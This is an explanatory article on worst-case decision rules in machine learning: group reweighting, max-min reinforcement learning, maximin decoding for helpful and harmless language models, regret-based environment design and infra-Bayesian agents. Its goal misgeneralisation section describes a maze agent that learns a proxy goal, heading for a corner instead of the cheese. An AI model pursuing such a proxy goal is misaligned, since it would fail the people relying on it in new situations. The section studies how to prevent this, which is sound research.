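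1. Train a separate model on each group.
2. Start with equal weights and combine the separate models' predictions into the best prediction for the current mixture.
3. Update the weights by multiplicative weights, so that groups with higher losses gain weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then either train a new model on the reweighted data or keep the combination of separate models.

With a step size of 0.02, the first update in the three-group example changes the weights from one third each to about 0.28, 0.25 and 0.48. The combined prediction is already 5.0. The middle group's weight then continues to shrink, because its loss is 16 while the other two groups' losses are 25. The method has to use the middle group's data to determine that those data will not affect the answer.

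Training the separate models takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. However, if the groups have different kinds of inputs, the builders must also estimate how common each input is in each group, which takes a lot of data when there are many features.

Thudi and Maddison first tested the method on sequences from three random processes, with small transformers (the type of network used in language models) as the separate models. MixMax found better mixtures than equal weights or the weights from group DRO, and its combined model had a lower worst-case loss than a model trained with group DRO. The advantage grew as the processes became less alike.

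They then applied it to XGBoost, a decision-tree method that had no existing group DRO algorithm. One task was to predict income from census data, and the other was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face as attractive, using their other labels for the same photograph. Some of their worst-group accuracy results are below.

| Task | Equal group weights | MixMax | Separate model for each group |
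|---|---|---|---|
| Income by sex, all features | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| Income by sex, one feature | 56.5% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Income by race, one feature | 53.7% | 53.7% | 60.0% |
| Face labels by age, all features | 75.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Face labels by age, ten features | 62.5% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Face labels by age, five features | 53.8% | 57.0% | 63.4% |

Thudi and Maddison tried twelve such settings. MixMax gained between 1.6 and 3.2 points in three of them and was within half a point of equal weights in the other nine. It tended to help more where separate models beat equal weights by a wider margin (the correlation was 0.79). This fits the conflict explanation. When the model has all the features, it can do fairly well on every group, so the weights hardly matter. When it has only a few, people it can't tell apart have different outcomes in different groups, so it has to compromise.

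Equal weights are competitive for such a simple method. They also let every group influence the result, so builders who worry about a group getting zero weight may prefer them even where worst-group accuracy is slightly lower.

### Several rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the objectives are often rewards that a single policy collects at the same time. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, consider traffic lights at a junction, where minimising the total waiting time could leave drivers on one road waiting much longer than the rest. They maximise the lowest value among the objectives, again as a game between a learner and an opponent who sets the weights:

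$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_k w_k V_k(\pi) + \tau \tilde H(\pi) - \tau_w H(w).$$

$V_k(\pi)$ is the expected total of reward $k$ under policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. The entropy $\tilde H$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the opponent spreads its weight over objectives. The $\tilde H$ term keeps the policy random, which is necessary when no deterministic policy achieves the maximin value. The $H$ term discourages the opponent from putting all its weight on the worst objective.

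The learner improves its policy for the current weights using a standard method. The new weights then have a simple formula:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \ \propto\ (w_k)^{\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1-\beta}{\tau_w} V_k\Big), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

This resembles multiplicative weights, except that the power $\beta$ makes the influence of old rounds fade. Plain multiplicative weights circles around the solution, as in the first section, so the learner has to average its policies over many rounds. Byeon and colleagues prove that, with the entropy terms, the latest policy and weights converge without averaging in problems small enough for the algorithm to store a value for each state and action.

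The entropy terms change the solution slightly. In the game from the first section, action A gives payoffs (4, 0) and B gives (0, 2). With $\tau_w = 0.5$ and a negligible entropy term for the learner, the probability of A rises from 1/3 to about 0.39, and the lower payoff falls from 1.33 to 1.22. Byeon and colleagues show that the loss in value is at most proportional to the two entropy coefficients.

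Spreading the weights also restores the influence of neglected data, though only gradually. If we add the same kind of entropy term to the three-group example with a coefficient of 3, the middle group gets about 2% of the weight, and the prediction barely changes from 5. With a coefficient of 30, the group gets about a quarter of the weight, and the prediction is 4.56 if the middle mean is 1 and 5.44 if it is 9.

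In the traffic experiments, each reward was the negative of the waiting time on one of four roads or one of sixteen lanes. The table below includes an adaptive version of the method, which also shifts weight towards rewards that tend to rise and fall with the worst one. Each figure is the lowest return among the objectives, so figures closer to zero are better.

| Method | Four roads | Four roads, uneven traffic | Sixteen lanes, uneven traffic |
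|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive version | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
| Basic version | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| All weight on the current worst objective | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Earlier max-min method | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because that method is essentially the basic version without the spreading of weights. Putting all the weight on whichever road is currently worst makes the learner jump from one road to another. The average-reward method used a different learning algorithm, so its poor results don't come only from its objective. On the four-road task, the basic version of the new method trained in 111 minutes, compared with 346 for the earlier max-min method, and used about a twentieth of the parameters.

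The results also depend on whether one finds the worst road before or after averaging over training runs. Byeon and colleagues took the worst road's return in each of five runs and then averaged these returns. The earlier work first averaged each road's return over the runs, which can hide neglected roads if different runs neglect different ones. On the sixteen-lane task, the same policies from the older method score −23,663 the first way and −17,754 the second.

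Byeon and colleagues report only minimum returns, so the experiments do not show how much total waiting time the fairer policies added. Maximin usually lowers the average somewhat, as in the game with A and B, where the average payoff falls from 2 to 4/3. Byeon and colleagues also say that the criterion works best when the objectives have the same units, as waiting times do.

### Choosing weights while a language model writes

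A developer who wants a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless can apply the maximin rule without retraining the model. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) introduces RMOD, a method that applies the rule as the model generates a response in short blocks.

1. The original model proposes several candidate blocks, typically 16 candidates of 16 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
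2. For each objective, a separately trained value function predicts the final reward if the original model continued from each candidate.
3. The method finds the worst-case weights for this set of candidates.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value and returns to step 1.

Behind step 3 is a game in which the policy also pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. For fixed weights, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each candidate $z$ by $\exp(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z))$, where $V_g(z)$ is the predicted reward on objective $g$ and $\lambda$ controls how far the policy may move. After substituting this policy into the game, only the weights remain to be found:

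$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \log E_{z}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big],$$

where the average is over candidates from the original model. This is a convex problem with one variable per objective, so solving it takes little time. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value. Any objective with a higher expected value has zero weight, like the middle group.

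Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce A, with rewards (4, 0) on the two objectives, or B, with rewards (0, 2). With $\lambda = 1$, the worst-case weights are about (0.22, 0.78). The exact policy then picks A one time in three, which gives an expected reward of 4/3 on each objective. Equal weights would pick A about 73% of the time, for expected rewards of 2.92 and 0.54. Their average of 1.73 is higher than 1.33, but the reward on the second objective is much lower.

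Step 4 departs from this exact solution. Under weights of (0.22, 0.78), A has a weighted value of 0.87 and B has 1.56, so RMOD would always keep B and get no reward on the first objective. Choosing the candidates randomly restores some variety in practice, but the method does not have the exact game's guarantee.

Son and colleagues found that a high $\lambda$ concentrated the weights on the worst reward and a low $\lambda$ left them nearly equal. The exact solution can do the reverse. In the example with A and B, all the weight goes to the second objective when $\lambda$ is below about 0.35, and the weights approach (1/3, 2/3) as $\lambda$ grows. The weights in the experiments probably stayed nearly equal because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when $\lambda$ is small.

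The experiments used Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. On a dataset that tests helpfulness and harmlessness, RMOD had a worst-case reward of 1.27, compared with 1.12 for the same procedure with equal weights and 0.78 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on both rewards. RMOD took 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, about 4% longer than similar methods with fixed weights.

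The advantage was smaller when a different model, GPT-4o, judged the responses. Son and colleagues counted a win when the lower of a response's two scores beat that of the original model's response. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, and equal weights won 57.6%. With roughly a thousand prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a difference this small could be due to chance. A model trained to imitate RMOD's responses won 57.9% of the time and took a tenth as long as RMOD to write its responses.

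The trade-off between objectives was clearer on a dataset with five rewards, one of them for safety. Equal weights raised the other rewards but did worse on safety, while RMOD raised safety but improved the other rewards less. In a third test, with up to ten values such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD kept a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of values tested, but both methods did worse as the number grew.

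When Son and colleagues removed safety from the five rewards, RMOD scored higher than equal weights on every remaining one. Maximin cannot fully explain this, because a method that truly maximised the average would not lose on every objective at once. Both methods rely on learned predictions of the final reward, and both choose each block as if the original model would write the rest, so part of RMOD's advantage here must come from how those approximations happened to affect the results.

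## Rare training examples that separate two goals

Training for the best average can neglect rare examples, just as training for the worst group can give another group's examples no influence, however many there are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost the same average reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that learned to go to the corner will walk past cheese anywhere else. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

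### Two theorems

Each maze is an objective here, and its payoff is the mouse's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The frequencies of the mazes in training form a fixed weighting $w_{\text{train}}$. Let $V(\pi; w)$ and $G(\pi; w)$ be the average payoff and average regret of policy $\pi$ under weighting $w$. The mouse is rewarded only for reaching the cheese, which is the true goal. Reaching the corner is a "proxy" goal that usually leads to the same behaviour.

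A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. An agent cannot learn the difference between the two goals from such a maze. A maze separates the goals by $C$ if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true payoff more than $C$ below the best possible. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of mazes separate the goals by $C$ during training, that a larger share $\beta$ do so after training, and that the rest are non-distinguishing in both cases.

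The theorem about averages concerns training that stops within $\epsilon$ of the best average payoff, as real training does. If $\alpha \le \epsilon$, some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal after training satisfies both

$$V(\pi; w_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; w_{\text{train}}) - \epsilon$$

and

$$V(\pi; w_{\text{new}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; w_{\text{new}}) - \beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. Its loss is zero in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. After training, its loss is more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of the mazes.

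The theorem about regret replaces the fixed weighting with the worst one. If a policy's largest expected regret is within $\epsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$V(\pi; w_{\text{new}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; w_{\text{new}}) - \epsilon$$

whatever mazes appear later, provided they belong to the set the worst case covered. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can do the best possible thing in each, with no regret anywhere. A policy within $\epsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every maze, and therefore under every weighting. The converse holds as well: only such policies stay within $\epsilon$ of the best under every possible weighting.

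Using the same $\epsilon$ in both theorems slightly favors minimax regret, because coming within 0.02 of the best payoff in every maze is much harder than coming within 0.02 of the best average. Whether training can achieve the harder goal is an empirical question.

### One maze in a hundred

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. A second mouse always heads for the cheese but gets lost 2% of the time in every maze, so it averages 0.98. Training to maximize the average score therefore favors the first mouse, even though it has the wrong goal.

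| Share of separating mazes | Average loss, corner mouse | Largest regret, corner mouse | Average loss and largest regret, clumsy mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 |

Minimax regret selects the clumsy mouse in every row. If 90% of later mazes separate the goals, the corner mouse's average falls to 0.1, while the clumsy mouse still averages 0.98.

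An exact expected-utility maximiser would not make this mistake, because with any positive share of separating mazes, going to the cheese without getting lost gives the highest average reward. The separating mazes are neglected because training is imperfect and the reward for fixing the last 1% is small. This matters only because the later mazes differ from the training mazes. If 1% of later mazes also separated the goals, the corner mouse would be the better of the two on average.

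Builders who expected the change could keep the expected-utility rule and choose a different prior. Giving half the weight to separating mazes would raise the corner mouse's average loss to 0.5. But to identify those mazes, they would have to guess which wrong goal the mouse will learn. A search for high regret can find them without that guess, because a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner does badly in exactly the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

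The method cannot find mazes that separate the two goals if the set of possible mazes contains none. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training may produce the wrong goal when the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. In that case the training payoffs don't favour either goal, so no rule that relies on them can tell which is right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. This is a substantial assumption, because builders are most likely to have overlooked errors in situations they seldom see.

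### Experiments with mice, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid, where each level is one particular maze with its contents. They gave each environment one generator for ordinary levels and another for levels that mostly separate the goals. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points, and tested each trained agent on separating levels.

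| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Separating share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

In the keys environment, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that overvalues keys wastes time collecting extra ones.

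Ordinary training here means domain randomisation, which draws random levels from the training mixture and maximises average reward. In the cheese environments, it ran for 200 million steps on 256 levels at a time, using roughly 1.6 million levels in total. At a separating share of 0.001%, only about 16 of those would separate the goals. Below the shares in the table, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but scored highly on the proxy goal in separating levels, so they had learned to navigate but not which goal to pursue.

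The regret-based methods keep a buffer of 4,096 levels and train only on levels from it.

1. Draw new levels from the training mixture and estimate the current agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates, and discard others to make room.
3. Train the agent on levels from the buffer and update their estimates.

This is robust prioritised level replay, or PLR. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels in the buffer, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could produce more separating levels from those it had already found, but could not produce the first one.

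Both methods need an estimate of the best possible payoff on each level. This was either the highest payoff any agent had reached on that level during training or the exact answer, computed from the map by an "oracle". When 1% of levels in the corner environment separated the goals, both methods learned the right goal with either estimate, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive share of such levels tested.

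At lower shares the other combinations began to fail, and at 0% neither method had any levels that separated the two goals to amplify. When the edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL found such levels and learned the right goal even at 0%. That supports the theory, but the builders had now supplied, through the edits, the variety that the training mixture lacked.

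The clearest failure was in the keys environment, where ACCEL with the cruder estimate did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom opens all three chests quickly by chance, so the best payoff seen in training was too low, and levels that should have had high regret appeared to have little. ACCEL's flexibility worsened this by filling the buffer with copies of the wrong levels.

Longer training helped domain randomisation somewhat. In the dish environment, it gradually learned the right goal at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even after 1,500 million steps, it did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods use more computation per training step, and took about 80 minutes per run in the cheese environments, compared with 40 for domain randomisation.

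The theorem about averages does not determine which of several nearly equal policies training will find. In the dish environment, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and included the cheese's only once. When each position appeared once, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares, so the dish's prominence in the input caused part of the original failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from how an agent was trained, using more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 new environments for each.

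### One maze without a solution

Maximising the lowest payoff does not work here, because random walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in such a maze, the lowest payoff possible, so maximin ranks a mouse that solves every other maze equal to one that sits still. In the same way, it ranked two treatments equally because both might cure no one.

The impossible maze does not affect the minimax regret choice, just as the state where both treatments fail did not, because only mazes where the mouse could have done better produce regret.

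Excluding impossible mazes would make maximin usable in this environment. Suppose the hardest solvable maze takes 100 steps. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, so the best payoff there is $0.999^{99}$, about 0.91. A maximin policy must then earn at least 0.91 in every maze, which it cannot do by going to an empty corner. It could still take longer than necessary in mazes where the cheese is close. In general, maximin requires no more in any level than the best payoff achievable in the hardest one, which is a weak requirement if the best achievable payoff varies greatly between levels.

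Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maximin by changing their methods to search for low payoffs instead of high regret. About 18% of the ordinary corner mazes were unsolvable, but unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the buffer for most training mixtures. The agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner. Indifference between policies explains only part of this, because an agent that never receives reward also has nothing to learn from.

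Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had already identified this problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They matched three ways of generating environments to classical decision rules: random generation to equal weights, a payoff-minimising adversary to maximin, and a regret-maximising adversary to minimax regret. In one of their examples, one policy scores 0 in each of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret picks the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

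Another of their examples shows a problem with averaging. A safe policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Each of five rivals scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each rival. If 75 or more counts as success, only the safe policy always succeeds, yet each rival averages 80 under equal weights. If lotteries are ruled out, minimax regret picks the safe policy, whose largest regret is 25 instead of 100. But choosing a rival uniformly at random gives an expected score of 80 in every environment and a largest regret of 20, so minimax regret would prefer this lottery, even though it fails one time in five.

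PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent. An adversary designs a maze, both agents attempt it, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents score 0. Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that only the second agent can solve. As the first agent improves, the mazes get harder. In a hand-built labyrinth that no agent had trained on, agents trained by PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the payoff-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did.

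### When the regret estimate is wrong

Later work found that practical estimates of regret are often poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) examined 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One common estimate rose slightly with the success rate, so it favoured levels the agent had already mastered. Exact regret worked well where they could calculate it.

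They proposed scoring a level by $p(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when the level is impossible. Training on high-scoring levels beat the existing methods in four environments. However, if the mouse with the wrong goal never reaches cheese outside the corner, then $p = 0$, and a separating maze gets the same score as an impossible one. If the mouse reaches the cheese by accident one time in ten, the maze scores 0.09, which may be enough to start correcting the goal.

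Others have kept regret and tried to improve the training. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that is proven to converge. Earlier guarantees applied only if training converged. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a regret estimate that better identifies difficult levels, and combines it with a generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds a level. The combination consistently beat existing methods, especially in large environments. Neither paper studies goal misgeneralisation directly, but both address weaknesses that made regret-based training fail in the keys environment or at very small shares.

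### Regret that no policy can remove

Data can be neglected even when regret is estimated perfectly, if the agent cannot see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and reaching the other end earns −1. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. In the ordinary mazes the most it can earn is 0.9, so its largest regret stays at 1 even if it fails all of them. An adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent stops learning about the ordinary ones.

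One test used 64 levers, only one of them correct. Pulling the correct lever was worth 1 and pulling any other was worth −1. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct. In the rest it could not, and all payoffs were ten times as large. Guessing at random in a hidden level has an expected payoff of about −9.7 when the best possible is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. Pulling a wrong lever when the correct one is visible has a regret of only 2. PLR, given exact regrets, trained almost entirely on the hidden levels and failed on the visible ones, although it could have learned to pull the visible correct lever without lowering its payoff on the hidden ones.

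The regret theorem guarantees less when the agent sees only part of its situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then add a term to its upper limit on the shortfall, equal to the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret in the new levels. If all the new levels have visible answers, this term is 19.7. Payoffs run only from −1 to 1, so a limit this large guarantees nothing.

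Beukman and colleagues repair this with ReMiDi, a method that solves a series of games. It first finds a minimax-regret policy and fixes that policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret levels. It then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeats. This keeps the original guarantee and puts the neglected levels back into training. ReMiDi solved every visible lever problem and did as well as possible on the hidden ones. In a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 257, while PLR scored −50 and a maximin version −49. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove. They note that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret were too inaccurate to single out the levels that contained it.

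## Infra-Bayesian agents: worst cases inside hypotheses, learning between them

Most of the rules so far take the worst case across a whole list of objectives. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents should learn and decide, the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and weighs the hypotheses against one another with an ordinary prior. It can therefore learn from data which hypothesis holds, but it stays pessimistic about anything that hypothesis leaves open.

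### Hypotheses that leave things open

The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. That is hard to believe for a real agent, because the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complicated. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy offer infra-Bayesianism as a solution, in which the agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of people who learn that a hot stove burns and stop touching it, while knowing very little about everything else.

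A hypothesis of this kind is a set of probability distributions. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit in a string is 0 consists of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the other bits.

Let $h(\pi)$ be the set of distributions that hypothesis $h$ allows when the agent follows plan $\pi$, and let $\zeta_h$ be the prior probability of $h$. The agent solves

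$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_h \zeta_h \min_{P \in h(\pi)} E_P[u].$$

This rule becomes the expected-utility rule if every set contains a single distribution, and the maximin rule if there is only one hypothesis. Researchers use the name "Murphy" for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution in each set.

### Testing a slot machine

Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, an agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5 or play a machine that pays either 1 or nothing. Under the first hypothesis, the machine's chance of paying is always between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the second, it is between 0.1 and 0.3. Within those limits, the chance can change in any way from round to round.

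A maximin agent that treats the two hypotheses as objectives never plays the machine, just as the maximin planner never adopted the new treatment. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead play 40 times and continue only if the machine pays out in more than 20 of those plays.

| Plan | Guarantee, first hypothesis | Guarantee, second hypothesis | Average with even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure payoff | 500 | 500 | 500 |
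| Always play the machine | 700 | 100 | 400 |
| Test the machine first | 699 | 484 | 591 |

The test loses about 16 under the second hypothesis and gains about 199 under the first, so it is worth running if the agent's prior on the first hypothesis is above about 7%.

Now suppose the machine has paid in 90% of 500 rounds, and someone offers the agent a sure 0.8 per round instead. The agent takes the offer. The record has all but ruled out the second hypothesis, so the agent can count on 0.7 per round from playing. But it can't count on more, because the first hypothesis allows the chance to drop to 0.7 in the next round, however well the machine has paid so far. A Bayesian who assumed a fixed rate would keep playing. The infra-Bayesian agent could learn to do the same only if its prior included a narrower hypothesis, such as one in which the chance always stays above 0.85.

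An infra-Bayesian agent can still choose between plans when one of its hypotheses allows disaster. Suppose we add a third hypothesis under which Murphy can reduce every payoff to 0, including the "sure" one. Plain maximin over the three hypotheses would then rank all plans equally. In the infra-Bayesian sum, the third hypothesis adds 0 to every plan's value, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The formula scores whole plans, but an agent usually has to act one step at a time. An ordinary update followed by the worst case can make it abandon its plan, as happened to the doctor who heard a patient's address. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe an update rule that avoids this. The agent stores pairs $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor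 and $b$ is a payoff that is already settled. After an observation $L$, each pair changes as follows, before a final rescaling:

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

Here $L$ equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the payoff of a history. The agent keeps the part of the distribution on histories that fit, and adds to $b$ what it would have earned in the histories now ruled out.

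Under this rule, when the doctor hears that a patient lives in the north, she still counts the losses she would have had in the south. Diagnosing flu therefore still has a worst-case loss of 1/3, the overall tuberculosis rate. Tossing a coin now has a worst-case loss of 2/3, so she keeps to her plan.

### What "learnable" means

A class of hypotheses is learnable if an agent with enough time can do almost as well as possible under each of them, without knowing in advance which one holds. Regret here compares worst cases. With payoffs in place of losses, the definition in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* is

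$$\text{regret}_h(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \min_{P \in h(\pi')} E_P[u]\ -\ \min_{P \in h(\pi)} E_P[u],$$

where $u$ is the average payoff with later rounds discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The class is learnable if there is a plan for each $\gamma$ such that regret under every hypothesis tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

If the true environment satisfies one of the hypotheses in a learnable class, an agent can therefore earn at least what that hypothesis guarantees, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient. In the slot-machine example, the guarantee is 0.7 per round, even if the machine really pays 0.9. For a countable learnable class, an agent that maximises the infra-Bayesian sum achieves this as long as it assigns every hypothesis a positive prior.

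Irreversible mistakes can make a class of hypotheses unlearnable. For example, if the agent's first move leads to either the best or the worst payoff forever, and two hypotheses disagree about which move leads to which, then no plan does well under both.

Bandit problems, where each outcome depends only on the action taken in that round, have no such traps, and classes of bandit hypotheses are always learnable. The agent plays whichever action has the highest average payoff so far, and tries the others less and less often. Murphy can mislead the agent by giving high payoffs for a while. But if some action guarantees an expected payoff of 0.7, its average will not stay below 0.7 for long, so the agent always has an action at least that good. Learning is also possible in worlds with finitely many hidden states if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

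Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how fast an agent can learn, proving upper and lower bounds on regret for some classes of bandit hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* gives better bounds for linear bandits and for reinforcement learning in small worlds, but does not address computation time.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) does address it, for hypotheses that restrict each action's average outcome by linear equations. In the paper's simplest method, the agent plays one action for $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, and enlarges the region only when a new average falls outside. Bad outcomes that have not yet occurred may lie outside the region, so the agent's worst-case estimates are optimistic. The agent picks the action with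 the highest estimate. If Murphy never uses some bad outcome, the agent never learns about it, but does not need to.

Over $T$ rounds, the total regret of this method is roughly $n + T/\sqrt{n}$, so blocks of about $T^{2/3}$ rounds give a regret of about $T^{2/3}$. The main theorem improves this to about $\sqrt{T}$, with computation time that grows only polynomially. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces total regret from 10,000 to 1,000. However, Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which makes an efficient algorithm for them unlikely.

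### Do other decision rules allow learning?

Decision theorists usually justify maximin with axioms about rational preferences. Kosoy has suggested testing decision rules by learnability instead, asking which ones keep natural classes of hypotheses learnable. These rules score a plan by a continuous function of the set of distributions it leads to, such as the lowest expected payoff over that set.

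Some other rules pass, including those that take a fixed mixture of the highest and lowest expected payoffs, which economists call the Hurwicz criterion. Kosoy shows that maximin makes the same choices if the set of distributions is suitably altered, so these rules are not very different from maximin. Rules under which enlarging the set never lowers its score also seem to pass. They treat nature as if it were helping the agent, and Kosoy does not find them very interesting.

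Adding up separate worst cases for two rewards does not work in general. Suppose action B always gives 0.3 on each reward. Under the first hypothesis, action A gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and Murphy chooses which. A's worst payoff on each reward is 0, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.6. Under the second hypothesis, A always gives (1, 0), so it scores 1.

An agent that tries A and keeps getting (1, 0) can't tell which hypothesis holds, and more data will not help. If it stays with A, it scores at most 0.3 under the first hypothesis, when it could have scored 0.6. If it switches to B, it scores 0.6 under the second hypothesis, when it could have scored 1. Maximin applied to the sum of the two rewards avoids this problem, because A is worth 1 under both hypotheses.

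Kosoy left open whether any other rules pass. Any that do could generalise infra-Bayesianism. If none do, that would be a new kind of justification for maximin, though only for people who already accept sets of distributions as hypotheses. The question doesn't cover minimax regret, whose score depends on what other plans would have achieved in the same environment. Kosoy originally proposed minimax regret for these agents, but moved to maximin because the mathematics was considerably simpler.

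### Bad behaviour after good luck

Kosoy found that the plain maximin rule can allow very poor choices after unexpectedly good events. Suppose an agent first receives $1 with probability $p$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. It then chooses between action a, worth $1, and action b, worth nothing.

An agent that always chooses a expects $1 + p$ dollars, so it is guaranteed at least one dollar. An agent that chooses a after receiving nothing and b after receiving the dollar earns exactly one dollar whatever $p$ is, because it gives up the second dollar whenever it receives the first. Both plans guarantee one dollar, so both are maximin plans. If $p$ had to be at least some small positive number $\epsilon$, always choosing a would guarantee $1 + \epsilon$ dollars and would be the only maximin plan.

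Kosoy's refinement, "subagent perfect minimax", builds on this last point.

1. Choose a finite list of possible histories, and consider only distributions in which each listed observation has at least a small probability, given what came before it.
2. Find a maximin plan for that smaller set.
3. Let the small probabilities shrink to zero, and take a limit of the resulting plans.
4. Repeat with longer and longer lists that eventually include every possible history, and take a limit again.

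Kosoy states without proof that such a plan always exists and is still a maximin plan. If the hypothesis also treats what follows an observation as separate from everything else, the agent has no reason to change its plan later. The refinement resembles subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires players to act sensibly even in positions they do not expect to reach. Beukman and colleagues later did something similar for minimax regret by solving a series of games.

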